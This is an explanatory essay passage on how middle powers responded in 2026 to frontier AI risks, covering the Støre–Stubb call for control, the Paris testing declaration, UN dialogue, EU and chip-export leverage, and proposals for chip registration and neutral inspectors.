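Most governments have no frontier developer and would have no say in how the winner of an AI race used its power. In September 2026, after company leaders had warned about losing control of AI, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said the same about their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

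On September 21, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first 22 signatories were leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore and the Netherlands. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea were not on the original list.

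The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to report serious incidents to one another. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could "enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed." That would address some gaps in the US and Chinese measures, but the signatories did not propose a limit on development. A week later, the Future of Life Institute's policy director called for pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*).

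On November 9, six governments, including France, Canada and the Netherlands, went a little further in Paris. They and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, promised to establish a common framework for testing frontier models, covering loss of control as well as misuse. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) also commits them to publishing non-sensitive test results. Google and Meta were not among the first signers.

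The UN moves more slowly. All 193 members took part in its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, where a White House adviser spoke for the United States about adoption and growth. Governments' top priority was getting help to build their own AI capacity, while most other groups ranked safety first. The next session is in May 2027, and the UN has not authorized any after that. In September the heads of major AI companies asked the UN to set controls on their technology, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

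The European Union has the most extensive AI law, but in the summer of 2026 it postponed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months. Tanner and colleagues list the EU, Germany and the Netherlands among those that in June joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals. The leaders of all three signed the call for control three months later. They evidently want both safer AI and a place in the American supply chain, which limits how hard they will push Washington.

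Britain mainly contributes expertise, because its AI Security Institute already tests frontier models. Three days after the Paris declaration, Britain and Norway made a non-binding agreement to share testing methods and look for military AI projects to develop together (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

These governments have more leverage over hardware. The Netherlands could refuse to let ASML export its machines, and South Korea is home to two of the three makers of advanced memory. But chip factories would keep running the machines they have, so a ban would take years to have much effect and would do little about an explosion driven by software. Washington could also retaliate. ASML's machines contain American parts, and South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection.

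Countries that supply advanced chips could plausibly require their companies to register every chip and its buyer. This would not slow anyone down at first, but it would create the records that a later agreement between the United States and China would need. Countries that host foreign data centers could also admit inspectors before any treaty required it.

Some of these governments might also provide the neutral monitor that Coe and Vaynman describe. Britain has the most experience testing frontier models, but it shares intelligence with the United States, so China would probably prefer inspectors from a country like Singapore.
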